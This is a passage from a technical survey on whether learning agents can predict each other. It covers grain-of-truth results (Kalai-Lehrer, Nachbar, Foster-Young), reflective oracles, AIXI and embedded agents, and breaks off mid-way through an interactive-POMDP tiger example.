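In ordinary play the models make the same predictions, so a Proposer that watches a million rounds still assigns the models its original probabilities. Suppose it then faces the Responder in a game that both know will not be repeated. In that game, I no longer matters, and the models make different predictions.

The Responder accepts an offer just above 0.15 under either model, which leaves the Proposer about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 leaves the Proposer about 0.95, but the Responder accepts it only if the reputation model is true. If the Proposer gives each model probability 0.5, the lower offer is worth 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 on average, so the Proposer offers just above 0.15. If the Proposer gives the reputation model probability 0.9, the lower offer is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 on average, slightly more than 0.85, so the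 Proposer makes the lower offer. If the Responder actually dislikes unfairness, it rejects that offer and both get nothing.

The Proposer only narrowly makes the mistake in this example, since it must assign the wrong model a probability above about 0.895. Seeing how the Responder reacts to a single offer between 0.05 and 0.15 in an unrepeated game could also distinguish the models. But Clifton expects the problem to be worse between strategic agents than in ordinary inference, because there are more models to consider when each agent may be modelling the other's model of it, and because an agent may deliberately hide its private information through its behaviour. He recommends choosing agents' priors carefully and making sure the agents can reason about many models that fit the data equally well.

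The Proposer's belief is well-specified throughout, since it assigns probability 0.1 to the true model. Watching more rounds of ordinary play would never raise that probability.

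## Can each agent learn to predict the other from its own prior?

Clifton's Proposer predicted the Responder well until the game changed. Even if two agents play the same game forever, each may fail to learn to predict the other if its prior doesn't cover the way the other actually behaves. In many games, it is hard to find priors that do this for both agents at once.

In a *repeated game*, the agents play the same game round after round, and each sees everything the other has done so far. A strategy is a *best response* to a belief about the other agent if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff given that belief. Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other. Later payoffs usually count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, for example, each round's payoff counts 0.9 times as much as the same payoff one round earlier.

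### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider agents that know their own payoffs and play a best response to their beliefs about each other's strategies. They assume that each agent's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. They prove that the agents then learn to predict each other, and that their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Neither agent has to know the other's payoffs, or even that the other is rational.

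A small calculation shows how much a grain of truth helps A predict B. Suppose B's strategy is deterministic and A initially gives it probability 1/1000. Whenever B takes an action to which A gave probability 1/2 or less, updating at least doubles the probability of B's true strategy. Ten doublings would take it above one, so this can happen at most nine times, however long the game lasts. If we count a mistake whenever A gave B's action probability 0.99 or less, A can make at most 687 mistakes. When B randomises, predicting B means giving the right probabilities to its actions.

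However, A learns to predict only what actually happens. *Belief Learning*, a survey of this literature, points out that A may be wrong forever about how B would react to something A never does. Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion therefore applies to the agents' play, not their full strategies. Repeated games also tend to have many equilibria, and the theorem does not guarantee that the agents will reach a good one.

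### A class that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer illustrate their condition with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one standard set of payoffs, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let gₙ be the strategy that cooperates for n rounds and then defects forever, but starts defecting sooner if either agent defects. The strategy g∞ never defects first. Game theorists call these *grim-trigger* strategies, because a single defection triggers endless punishment.

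Suppose A is certain that B is playing one of them, but not which. A's best response is then also one of them, for reasons that Wyeth and colleagues set out:

1. Once anyone has defected, B will defect forever, so A should too.
2. Until then, both agents have always cooperated, so A only has to decide when to defect first, if ever.
3. Cooperating for n rounds and then defecting is gₙ, and never defecting first is g∞.

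For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and A thinks B is playing either g₃ or g∞. If A gives g∞ a probability below about 0.15, A should play g₂, which defects in round 3, just before g₃ would. Otherwise A should play g∞.

So if both agents give every grim-trigger strategy some positive probability, both have a grain of truth, whatever the exact probabilities. They either cooperate forever or defect forever from some round on.

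### Why tit-for-tat breaks it

*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous action. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that if we add tit-for-tat to the class, the class no longer contains the best response.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.5. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating forever earns 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, and defecting forever earns 5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 6. Every other strategy in the enlarged class also earns 6. But tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating one round after the other agent does, so A can earn more by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which yields 5 + 0 + 1.25 + 0 + … = 6⅔.

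Suppose A gives tit-for-tat probability 0.9 and divides the rest among the grim-trigger strategies in any way. No strategy in the class earns more than 6 against a grim trigger either, so none is worth more than 6 to A. Alternating is worth 0.9 × 6⅔ = 6 from the tit-for-tat case alone, plus something against the grim triggers. A's best response is therefore outside the class. If B's prior covers only the class, B gives A's real strategy probability zero.

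We could add the alternating strategy, but we would then have to include the best responses to the larger class too. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. For instance, *Belief Learning* reports that if each agent thinks the other remembers only the last k rounds, a best response requires remembering more than k rounds. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy positive probability.

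### Nachbar's theorem

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), John Nachbar showed that this difficulty affects many games and many classes of strategies. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005) generalises the result.

The simplest illustration is *matching pennies*. In each round, A and B each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

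Suppose each agent is certain that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. If B has shown six heads and four tails, A assigns probability 7/12 to heads in the next round. A's best response is to show heads with probability 1. A's choices therefore depend on what B has done, although B is certain that they don't, and the same is true with the roles reversed. A 2003 draft of *Beliefs in Repeated Games* compares this to each player being certain that they are more sophisticated than the other.

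Nachbar's theorem is about the strategies that each agent anticipates from the other. Wyeth and colleagues list four conditions that no such class can meet together:

- *Learnability*: if both agents follow strategies in the class, each learns to predict the other.
- *Caution and symmetry*: if the class contains a strategy for one agent, it also contains simple variants for both, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
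- *Purity*: for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives at least some fixed minimum probability.
- *Consistency*: the class contains a strategy for each agent that is at least nearly a best response to its beliefs, and stays so after every history the agent thinks possible.

In matching pennies, the contradiction arises as follows:

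1. By consistency, the class contains a nearly optimal strategy for A.
2. If this strategy randomises, purity supplies a deterministic strategy, s, that uses only actions the first takes reasonably often. Those actions can't be much worse than the alternatives, or the first strategy would not be nearly optimal. So s is nearly optimal too.
3. By caution and symmetry, the class contains a strategy for B that shows tails whenever s shows heads, and heads whenever s shows tails. Nachbar calls it the *evil twin* of s.
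4. If A plays s against the evil twin, A loses every round. By learnability, A eventually predicts this almost perfectly.
5. A then expects to go on losing with s, although it could break even on average by tossing a fair coin. So s is not nearly optimal after all.

The argument requires only that A could learn to predict B if B played the evil twin, whether or not B actually does.

The theorem applies at every discount factor below one if each agent can guarantee itself more by randomising than by any fixed action. In matching pennies, an agent guarantees itself only −1 with a fixed action, but an average of 0 by flipping a fair coin to choose. The theorem also applies to sufficiently impatient agents in any game where neither has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives. Defecting is such an action in the prisoner's dilemma, so the grim-trigger example does not contradict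 the theorem.

Many natural classes of strategies meet the conditions of caution, symmetry and purity, including the class of all strategies with a k-round memory and the class of all strategies that a computer program can carry out. Letting the agents optimise only approximately does not help, even if they also randomise. The 1997 paper had left that combined case open, and the later paper settled it.

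The agents may still predict each other despite the theorem. If each is certain of the other's true strategy and the strategies are in equilibrium, both predict perfectly. They violate only the condition that they anticipate a wide enough range of strategies. *Belief Learning* adds that consistency isn't necessary for learning, since agents using variants of the simple forecasting rule above reach equilibrium in many games. But the theorem does rule out explaining successful prediction by open-mindedness alone. If agents have learnable and consistent beliefs in these games, those beliefs already leave out some strategies in a way that suits the other agent's behaviour.

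### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young (2001) show in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that prediction can fail whatever priors the agents have, and even if the agents are not Bayesian.

In ordinary matching pennies, two rational agents can predict each other's odds if both toss fair coins. Each is then indifferent between heads and tails, so tossing a coin is a best response. Foster and Young remove this indifference by adding a small random number to every payoff before the game starts. The payoffs then stay fixed, and each agent knows only its own payoffs.

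Suppose for now that the agents care only about the current round, and that A gets 1 + x instead of 1 for a match on heads, with A's other payoffs unchanged.

1. If A is sure to show tails and B predicts this, B shows heads for sure. If A predicts that, A shows heads instead. Every other pair of definite actions has the same problem, so both agents can predict well only if at least one randomises.
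2. A randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If A gives probability p to B showing heads, heads is worth p(1 + x) − (1 − p) and tails is worth (1 − p) − p. These are equal only if x = 2/p − 4.
3. A's forecast p depends on the history of play. It does not depend on x as well, because B doesn't know x and can react only to what it has seen. After any given history, therefore, only one value of x would make A indifferent.
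4. The finite histories can be numbered, so only countably many values of x could ever make A indifferent. A number drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of them.
5. The same is true of B. With probability one, neither agent ever randomises, so in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

Agents that care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might respond to each other in predictable patterns, and whether they are indifferent depends on all their later payoffs. Foster and Young prove that, to predict each other well, both agents would still have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again has probability zero.

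Their theorem covers two-player games in which one agent's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses every action, provided the random changes are small enough. The agents must maximise their expected payoffs exactly, but they can have any discount factors below one and use any learning rule based on observed actions. With probability one, the average squared error of at least one agent's forecasts does not shrink to zero. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, at least one agent must then lack a grain of truth. This is unsurprising when payoffs come from a continuum, since B might then have any of uncountably many strategies.

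However, the theorem uses a demanding standard, by which A is mistaken to give heads probability 1/2 when B's payoffs make B certain to show heads. A doesn't know those payoffs, so 1/2 may be the best forecast available. *Belief Learning* describes how B's choices can be deterministic for B and still look random to A, who keeps learning about B's payoffs but never learns enough to predict the next action. *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that in games with private information, one should look for an equilibrium in the agents' beliefs instead of in their true strategies. By that standard, the agents in Foster and Young's game need not have failed.

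### Weaker requirements

Foster and Young's proof depends on agents that switch from always showing heads to always showing tails when the expected payoffs change by the slightest amount. Noguchi (2006), in *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, considers agents whose odds of showing heads change smoothly with the expected payoffs. If heads is very slightly better, such an agent shows it slightly more than half the time. A small change in its payoffs changes these odds only slightly, and the other agent can learn to predict them.

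Noguchi proves that, for any margin of error and any limit on the agents' patience, some priors bring such agents within that margin of a Nash equilibrium, whatever their payoffs and even if they do not know each other's. The agents can also approximately predict every strategy they could have learned to predict with any other priors chosen beforehand. His construction adapts a method from Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), in which agents test a hypothesis about each other against recent play and replace it if it fails.

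Noguchi's result shows that Foster and Young's result depends on exact optimisation. Nachbar's theorem still holds for Noguchi's agents, but it does not stop them from reaching an approximate equilibrium. The main limitation is that Noguchi designs the agents' priors together, so there is no guarantee that two agents who arrive with their own priors will reach such an equilibrium.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, questions whether agents need to predict an evil twin. Suppose both agents win 1 if their coins differ and lose 1 if they match. The evil twin of a deterministic strategy is an exact copy of it, so B loses every round along with A. If B could predict A, B would not play this way. Norman therefore requires only that agents learn to predict the play that results when both respond nearly optimally to their beliefs. Agents can meet this requirement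 in many coordination games, even with a rich class of strategies, but they still cannot meet it in matching pennies, because the evil twin wins every round.

Another approach is to weaken the grain of truth condition. *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium* (Battigalli and Bordoli, 2022) requires only that, from some date on, each agent gives positive probability to what it will actually observe. Play then converges to a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each agent's beliefs agree with everything it sees but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

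None of these three results provides a rich class of strategies that contains exact best responses in matching pennies. Wyeth and colleagues construct one by giving up purity and using reflective oracles. These are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device.

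## Can computable agents include each other among their hypotheses?

Suppose two computer programs, A and B, play matching pennies, and each has the other's full code. The obvious way for each to predict the other is to run the other's code, but then A runs a copy of B that runs a copy of A, and so on without end, and neither ever shows a coin. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* where a man tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned by reasoning about what his opponent thinks he is thinking.

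*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that the problem would remain even if the programs had some other way to predict each other. Both programs are deterministic, and two players trying to win at matching pennies cannot predict each other if neither randomises, as in Foster and Young's argument. A *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't help either. It would let A predict every ordinary program, but B is no longer an ordinary program if it has an oracle too.

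### An ideal learner outside its own hypotheses

A learner could avoid the loop by considering many programs that B might be running and learning from B's behaviour which one is right. The most ambitious design of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It builds on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method whose hypotheses include every program that generates a sequence of data. A hypothesis whose shortest description takes K bits gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. AIXI uses the same kind of prior over environments and always takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes in any environment that a program can simulate.

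However, no program can simulate AIXI. Some of its hypotheses are programs that at some point run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that AIXI is not even *limit-computable*, which would require a program whose successive guesses at AIXI's choices always settle on the right ones. A version that accepts slightly less than the best reward is limit-computable, but still too complex to be among AIXI's hypotheses. So two AIXIs that play each other lack a grain of truth and are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

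Weaker learners have the same problem. Suppose some program could learn to predict every sequence that any program generates. A second program could run this learner on its own output so far and always output whichever bit the learner considers less likely. The learner should be able to predict this sequence, since a program generates it, but it never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2.

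Making the learner stronger does not remove the difficulty. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that if the hypotheses are programs with access to some deterministic oracle, that oracle is not enough to compute the forecasts of the best predictor for them. A stronger oracle is enough, but programs that use it are not among the hypotheses.

### An oracle that may answer at random

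Fallenstein and colleagues escape from this series with an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. A question consists of a program T, which may flip coins and consult the oracle, and a number p. It asks whether T outputs 1 with probability above p. If T always stops and outputs 0 or 1, a *reflective oracle* must follow this rule:

- If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is yes.
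- If T outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The third case prevents a contradiction. Let T be a program that queries the oracle on whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

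1. Suppose r is below 1/2. T then outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle must say yes for certain. That makes r equal to 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose r is above 1/2. T then outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle must say no for certain. That makes r equal to 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. Suppose r is exactly 1/2. T then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows any odds, including these.

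The oracle must therefore answer yes half the time. An oracle that always gave the same answer to the same question would break the rule, whichever answer it gave. If T's query used 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7, so that T output 1 with probability 0.3.

With a reflective oracle, A can find out how likely B is to show heads without running B. A first asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, then asks about 3/4 if the answer is yes or 1/4 if it is no, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after ten questions the range is less than 0.001 wide. B can do the same with A, and neither has to wait for the other to finish.

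The rule also covers programs that may never stop. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle picks a number between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers every question about the program as if that were its probability of outputting 1. The programs that stall AIXI therefore become ordinary hypotheses that give each output a definite probability.

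### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle's answers depend on how programs behave, and the programs' behaviour depends on the oracle's answers, so it is not obvious that any oracle can follow the rule. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that one can. A table that gives the probability of a yes for every question determines how programs would behave, and we can then apply the rule to that behaviour to write a new table. A table that can come out of this process unchanged describes a reflective oracle.

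For the program T above, the relevant entry is r. The new entry must be 1 if r is below 1/2 and 0 if r is above 1/2, and it can be anything from 0 to 1 if r is exactly 1/2. The graph of the new entry against r therefore has a vertical drop from 1 to 0 at r = 1/2. The diagonal, where the new entry equals r, must cross this graph, and it does so halfway down the drop. Without random answers, the vertical part would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

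A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani extends this picture to tables with many entries, and Ky Fan extended the theorem to tables with infinitely many in 1952. John Nash had used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. For suitable finite sets of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game in which any Nash equilibrium gives the odds for the oracle's answers.

### Approximation without computation

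The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding the answers. Leike and colleagues supply one by showing that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm numbers all the questions and works in stages. At stage k, it does the following:

1. It considers tables of answers to the first k questions, with each probability a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
2. It runs the programs in those questions for at most k steps, to check whether a table already breaks the rule.
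3. It picks a table that passes the check and agrees, up to rounding, with the table from the previous stage. If there is none, it goes back and changes an earlier table.

Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the algorithm changes the table at each stage only finitely often, and the answer to every question eventually converges. But no one can ever tell from the output whether the algorithm will still revise an answer.

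No program can calculate the odds of the oracle's answers to a known accuracy. Suppose one could, and let T′ be a program that calculates, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes to "Does T′ output 1 with probability above 1/2?" If the result is above 1/2, T′ outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. Nothing in T′ is random, so its output is certain and the oracle must give a definite answer. An accuracy of 1/3 is enough to tell a definite yes from a definite no, so T′ outputs the opposite of what the oracle's answer predicts, which is a contradiction. The earlier program T avoids this because it receives only one random answer, not the odds behind it.

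### Games with a single round

Fallenstein and colleagues apply their oracle to games with a single round. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and an agent has two actions, heads and tails. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(expected payoff of heads − expected payoff of tails + 1) ÷ 2

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the answer is yes it plays heads, and if not it plays tails. It therefore takes the better action, and leaves ties to the oracle.

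In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let a and b be the probabilities that A and B show heads. A's expected payoff is b for heads and 1 − b for tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability b. A therefore shows heads if b is above 1/2. B wants the coins to differ, so it shows heads if a is below 1/2. These rules are consistent only if a and b are both 1/2, so the oracle has to answer both agents' questions with even odds.

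Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes them play it. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they drive on the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. One reflective oracle makes both drive on the left, another makes both drive on the right, and a third makes both choose at random. Clifton's problem of selecting an equilibrium remains, because whoever supplies the oracle selects the equilibrium.

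### Learning over many rounds

Leike and colleagues move from single rounds to agents that learn. Their agents' hypotheses are all the programs that can consult a given reflective oracle. Two results show that agents with these hypotheses can include each other:

- The average of all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, is what an agent uses to predict. After the oracle has filled in the odds for programs that never stop, this average is itself one of the hypotheses.
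- A program with the oracle can carry out a best response to this average. It compares the long-run values of its actions by asking the oracle, as in the single-round game.

Each agent's hypotheses therefore include environments that contain several of these agents. The class also contains every strategy that an ordinary program can follow, including tit-for-tat, which made the class of grim-trigger strategies fail. The best response in the class may be random, because the oracle may break ties at random. Deterministic best responses also exist, but they are typically outside the class.

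A grain of truth is not enough to ensure that agents approach an equilibrium if they don't know which game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, A repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, while B always shows heads. A wins two rounds in three, although it could win them all by always showing heads. But A's prior assigns a high probability to never getting a reward again if it breaks its pattern, and B has a similar prior about its own pattern. Neither finds the risk worth taking, so they never learn that it isn't real and never approach an equilibrium.

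Leike and colleagues avoid this with *Thompson sampling*. An agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. This makes the agents explore enough. In any computable game, the probability that each agent is playing nearly a best response approaches one.

### What the 2025 paper adds

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about Bayesian agents that know the game and do not deliberately experiment. The 2016 paper said that convergence for such agents follows immediately from the theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, point out that the paper neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies that the theorem needs. The paper also said that all the agents must know that the others are Bayesian, but this knowledge turns out to be unnecessary.

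The 2025 paper constructs the class and gives the proof. In any repeated game with computable payoffs, with probability one, the agents' play eventually gets arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient agents end up showing heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian agent never expects to gain by randomising.

The hard part is finding a belief about the opponent that covers every strategy in the class and also belongs to the class. Simplicity weights such as 2⁻ᴷ may add up to less than one, and a program can approximate them only from below. To get the probability of the opponent's next action, an agent has to divide by the probability of the history so far. If it has only a lower bound on that probability, the result could be too high.

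Wyeth and colleagues therefore write a program that queries the oracle for the probability that the program itself assigns to the history so far. The query covers only earlier rounds, so it is not circular. For each strategy in the class, the resulting belief assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy assigns it. An agent with this belief has a grain of truth whichever of these strategies its opponent follows.

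### Escaping the impossibility theorems

The class meets three of Nachbar's four conditions, so it must fail the fourth, purity. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a strategy that works through a numbered list of all programs that can consult the oracle. In round n, it queries the oracle on whether the nth program would show heads with probability above 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Every deterministic strategy in the class is the nth program for some n, so in round n it makes a choice that their strategy has no chance of making.

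Nachbar's proof needs such a deterministic strategy to build its evil twin. Without purity, A can have a nearly optimal strategy that depends on random answers from the oracle. B can find out the odds of each answer, but the oracle draws a new answer every time, so asking the same question doesn't tell B which answer A received.

Foster and Young's agents failed because random changes to their payoffs made exact ties between actions almost impossible. Wyeth and colleagues give two reasons why this does not apply to their agents. First, the payoffs in their games must be computable, and numbers drawn from a continuous range are almost never computable. Second, the ties need not be a coincidence. The agents' hypotheses include programs that may never stop, and the oracle sets the probabilities for these programs, so it can make two actions exactly equal in value.

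The second reason explains how the agents randomise. The first only excludes the games Foster and Young considered, where their result still holds.

### One oracle for all agents

All these results assume that the agents use the same oracle. If B used a different one, its strategy might not match any program that A can consider. Wyeth and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty for agents with different sets of actions. They prefer a single oracle that handles every agent's actions, because separate oracles would have to answer questions about each other consistently.

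A can work out B's odds because both use the same oracle, just as A could work out B's beliefs in the coin examples because both used the same table of worlds. The agents don't need a common prior in either case, since the class contains best responses for every reasonable prior over it. But a shared oracle is a stronger assumption than a shared table, because it also determines how ties are broken. In the driving example, that is enough to determine which side of the road both agents choose.

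Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to see how to justify it. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. The comparison with culture seems weak, because an oracle has to answer every question about every program, whereas a culture gives people conventions for familiar situations.

Limit-computability does not solve the problem either. Two agents that ran the same search for the same number of stages would have the same provisional answers, but they would first have to agree on which search to run and when to stop.

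### Agents that are part of their own hypotheses

The agents discussed so far have beliefs about an environment and treat their own choices as separate from it. Meulemans and colleagues instead give each agent beliefs over *universes*. A universe generates both the agent's actions and its observations, so it contains the agent. After each round, the agent updates on what it did and what it saw.

An agent's own action can then be evidence about other agents. Suppose A is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that is probably a copy of A. With the payoffs used earlier, A might have these beliefs:

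| Universe | Probability | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 3 |
| Only A cooperates | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only B cooperates | 0.05 | 5 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 1 |

If A cooperates, the first two rows remain, and A expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If A defects, the last two remain, and A expects 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so A cooperates. An agent that treated its own choice as unrelated to B's would give B an even chance of cooperating, whatever it chose itself. It would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

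A's reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that A would be most pleased to learn it had taken. *Causal decision theory* considers only an action's effects, and recommends defecting because A's choice does not affect B's. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible, and partly because current AI models predict actions and observations in the same conditional way. Neither reason would persuade someone who thinks A should defect.

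These agents condition on their own actions, so they risk the division by zero that Demski and Garrabrant described. Meulemans and colleagues avoid it by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. An agent can meet this requirement by including among its hypotheses one universe in which everything happens at random. It is then never certain what it will do next, as the weak thesis about deliberation requires.

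The grain of truth condition also becomes circular, because the true universe includes the agent's own strategy, which depends on the agent's prior. If a designer changes the prior to include the truth, the truth may change too. Meulemans and colleagues solve this in two ways. They extend reflective oracles to universes, and they introduce the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that programs among its own hypotheses can use to make their predictions. They prove that such a predictor exists.

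The two papers from 2025 also fill a gap in Self-AIXI, a design that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. The argument that it eventually acts as well as AIXI depends on its strategy being among its hypotheses about itself, and reflective oracles provide a class of strategies for which this is true.

### Equilibria between similar agents

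In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected with other agents' choices. An *embedded equilibrium* is the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium that takes into account how similar the agents really are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games, agents with a grain of truth come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. They come close to an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. If the agents see only part of what happens, or do not know their own payoffs in advance, they approach a weaker, correlated form of subjective embedded equilibrium.

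As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the agents may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Two agents could therefore cooperate, or fail to, because they assume a similarity between them that they never test.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is reasonable for agents to believe in such similarities. They prove that a prior that favours short descriptions always links the agent's strategy with its environment. For example, if a program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes only slightly more, while a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. Averaged over the universes in the prior, an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well as one that keeps its beliefs about itself and its environment separate. They add that it may do no better in a particular universe, even one where the agents are very similar.

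### Hypotheses that cover only part of the other agent

Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) instead allows hypotheses that describe the other agent only partially. As Kusum explains, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The set must be *convex*, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. For example, one hypothesis could be that B cooperates with probability at least 0.8 whenever A has just cooperated. It includes every distribution for which this is true, and doesn't restrict what B does at other times.

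Kosoy constructs a forecaster for any countable list of such hypotheses that meets certain conditions. Its forecasts come to agree with every true hypothesis on the list. B can then be far more complicated than anything A could describe, as long as A's list contains some true hypotheses about B. But such a hypothesis gives only a range for an action's expected payoff, so A needs a further rule to choose between actions, such as comparing their worst cases.

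Kusum proves a related result for Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle. Suppose that in a sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule at all. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this. They chose the odd bits by looking at the predictor's own forecasts, so as to keep misleading it about the even ones. With a reflective oracle the predictor succeeds, for the following reasons:

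1. Take a hypothesis that follows the rule for the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits.
2. A program with the oracle can work out the predictor's forecasts, so this mixed hypothesis is one of the predictor's own.
3. A Bayesian predictor's total loss, measured by the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened, can exceed that of any of its hypotheses by at most a fixed amount.
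4. The two do equally well on the odd bits, and the mixed hypothesis is always right about the even ones. The predictor's total loss on the even bits is therefore limited, so its forecasts for them approach certainty.

The argument extends to rules that only restrict the probability of the next bit to some range. If the description of the rule, together with a constant that depends on the predictor, comes to 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most

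100 × ln 2 ÷ (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 3,466.

The proof does not require the odd bits to come from a program, with or without an oracle, so A could learn a computable rule about B's behaviour even if B used a different oracle. For forecasting, this relaxes the assumption that the agents share an oracle, but Kusum's theorem does not establish how A should act or whether the two agents would reach an equilibrium.

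Kusum also constructs a predictor that can replace the oracle as a source of hypotheses. It stores information about every other hypothesis in its forecasts for histories that consist of a run of ones followed by a single zero. If another hypothesis gives some bit probability p, one of these forecasts is set to 1/3 + p/3. Any sequence passes through at most one such history, so the predictor still gives each sequence at least a third of the probability it gave before. An ordinary program can calculate every hypothesis in the class from the predictor's forecasts alone. Agents could share such a predictor instead of an oracle, but they would all have to use the same one.

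## What can agents with limited memory and computing time do instead?

No real machine can contain a reflective oracle, and even a shared table of worlds can grow too long to store. The usual solution is for an agent to model its partner's beliefs, the partner's beliefs about beliefs, and so on, only up to a fixed depth.

### Stopping at a fixed level

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model of a single agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. The agent has a probability for each state of the world, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses actions for their long-run payoff. In an *interactive POMDP*, a state also includes a model of the other agent, which can contain that agent's beliefs, as Harsanyi's types do.

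To keep the nesting finite, they build these models from the bottom up:

- A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, and treats the other agent's actions as noise.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about level-0 models of the other agent.
- A level-2 agent also considers level-1 models, and so on.

Each level refers only to lower ones, so the calculation of an agent's beliefs always comes to an end.

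In their main example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. In each round, A and B can each open a door or listen. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, -100 for finding the tiger, and -1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time, and may also hear a creak if the other agent opens a door. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door.

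Suppose A is at level 1 and B is at level 0. A thinks the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, and knows that B thinks so too. A listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. It then updates as follows:

1. A works out what B did. An agent that gives each side probability 0.5 does best to listen, so A concludes that B listened.
2. A works out what B may now believe. B's probability for "left" is 0.85 if B heard a growl from the left, and 0.15 if B heard one from the right. If the tiger is on the left, B heard it there with probability 0.85. This gives the third column of the table.
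3. A takes its own growl into account. It multiplies the rows with the tiger on the left by 0.85 and the other rows by 0.15, then scales the results up so that they add to one. The silence changes nothing, because it is equally likely in every row.

| Tiger | B's probability for "left" | Before A's growl | After A's growl |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
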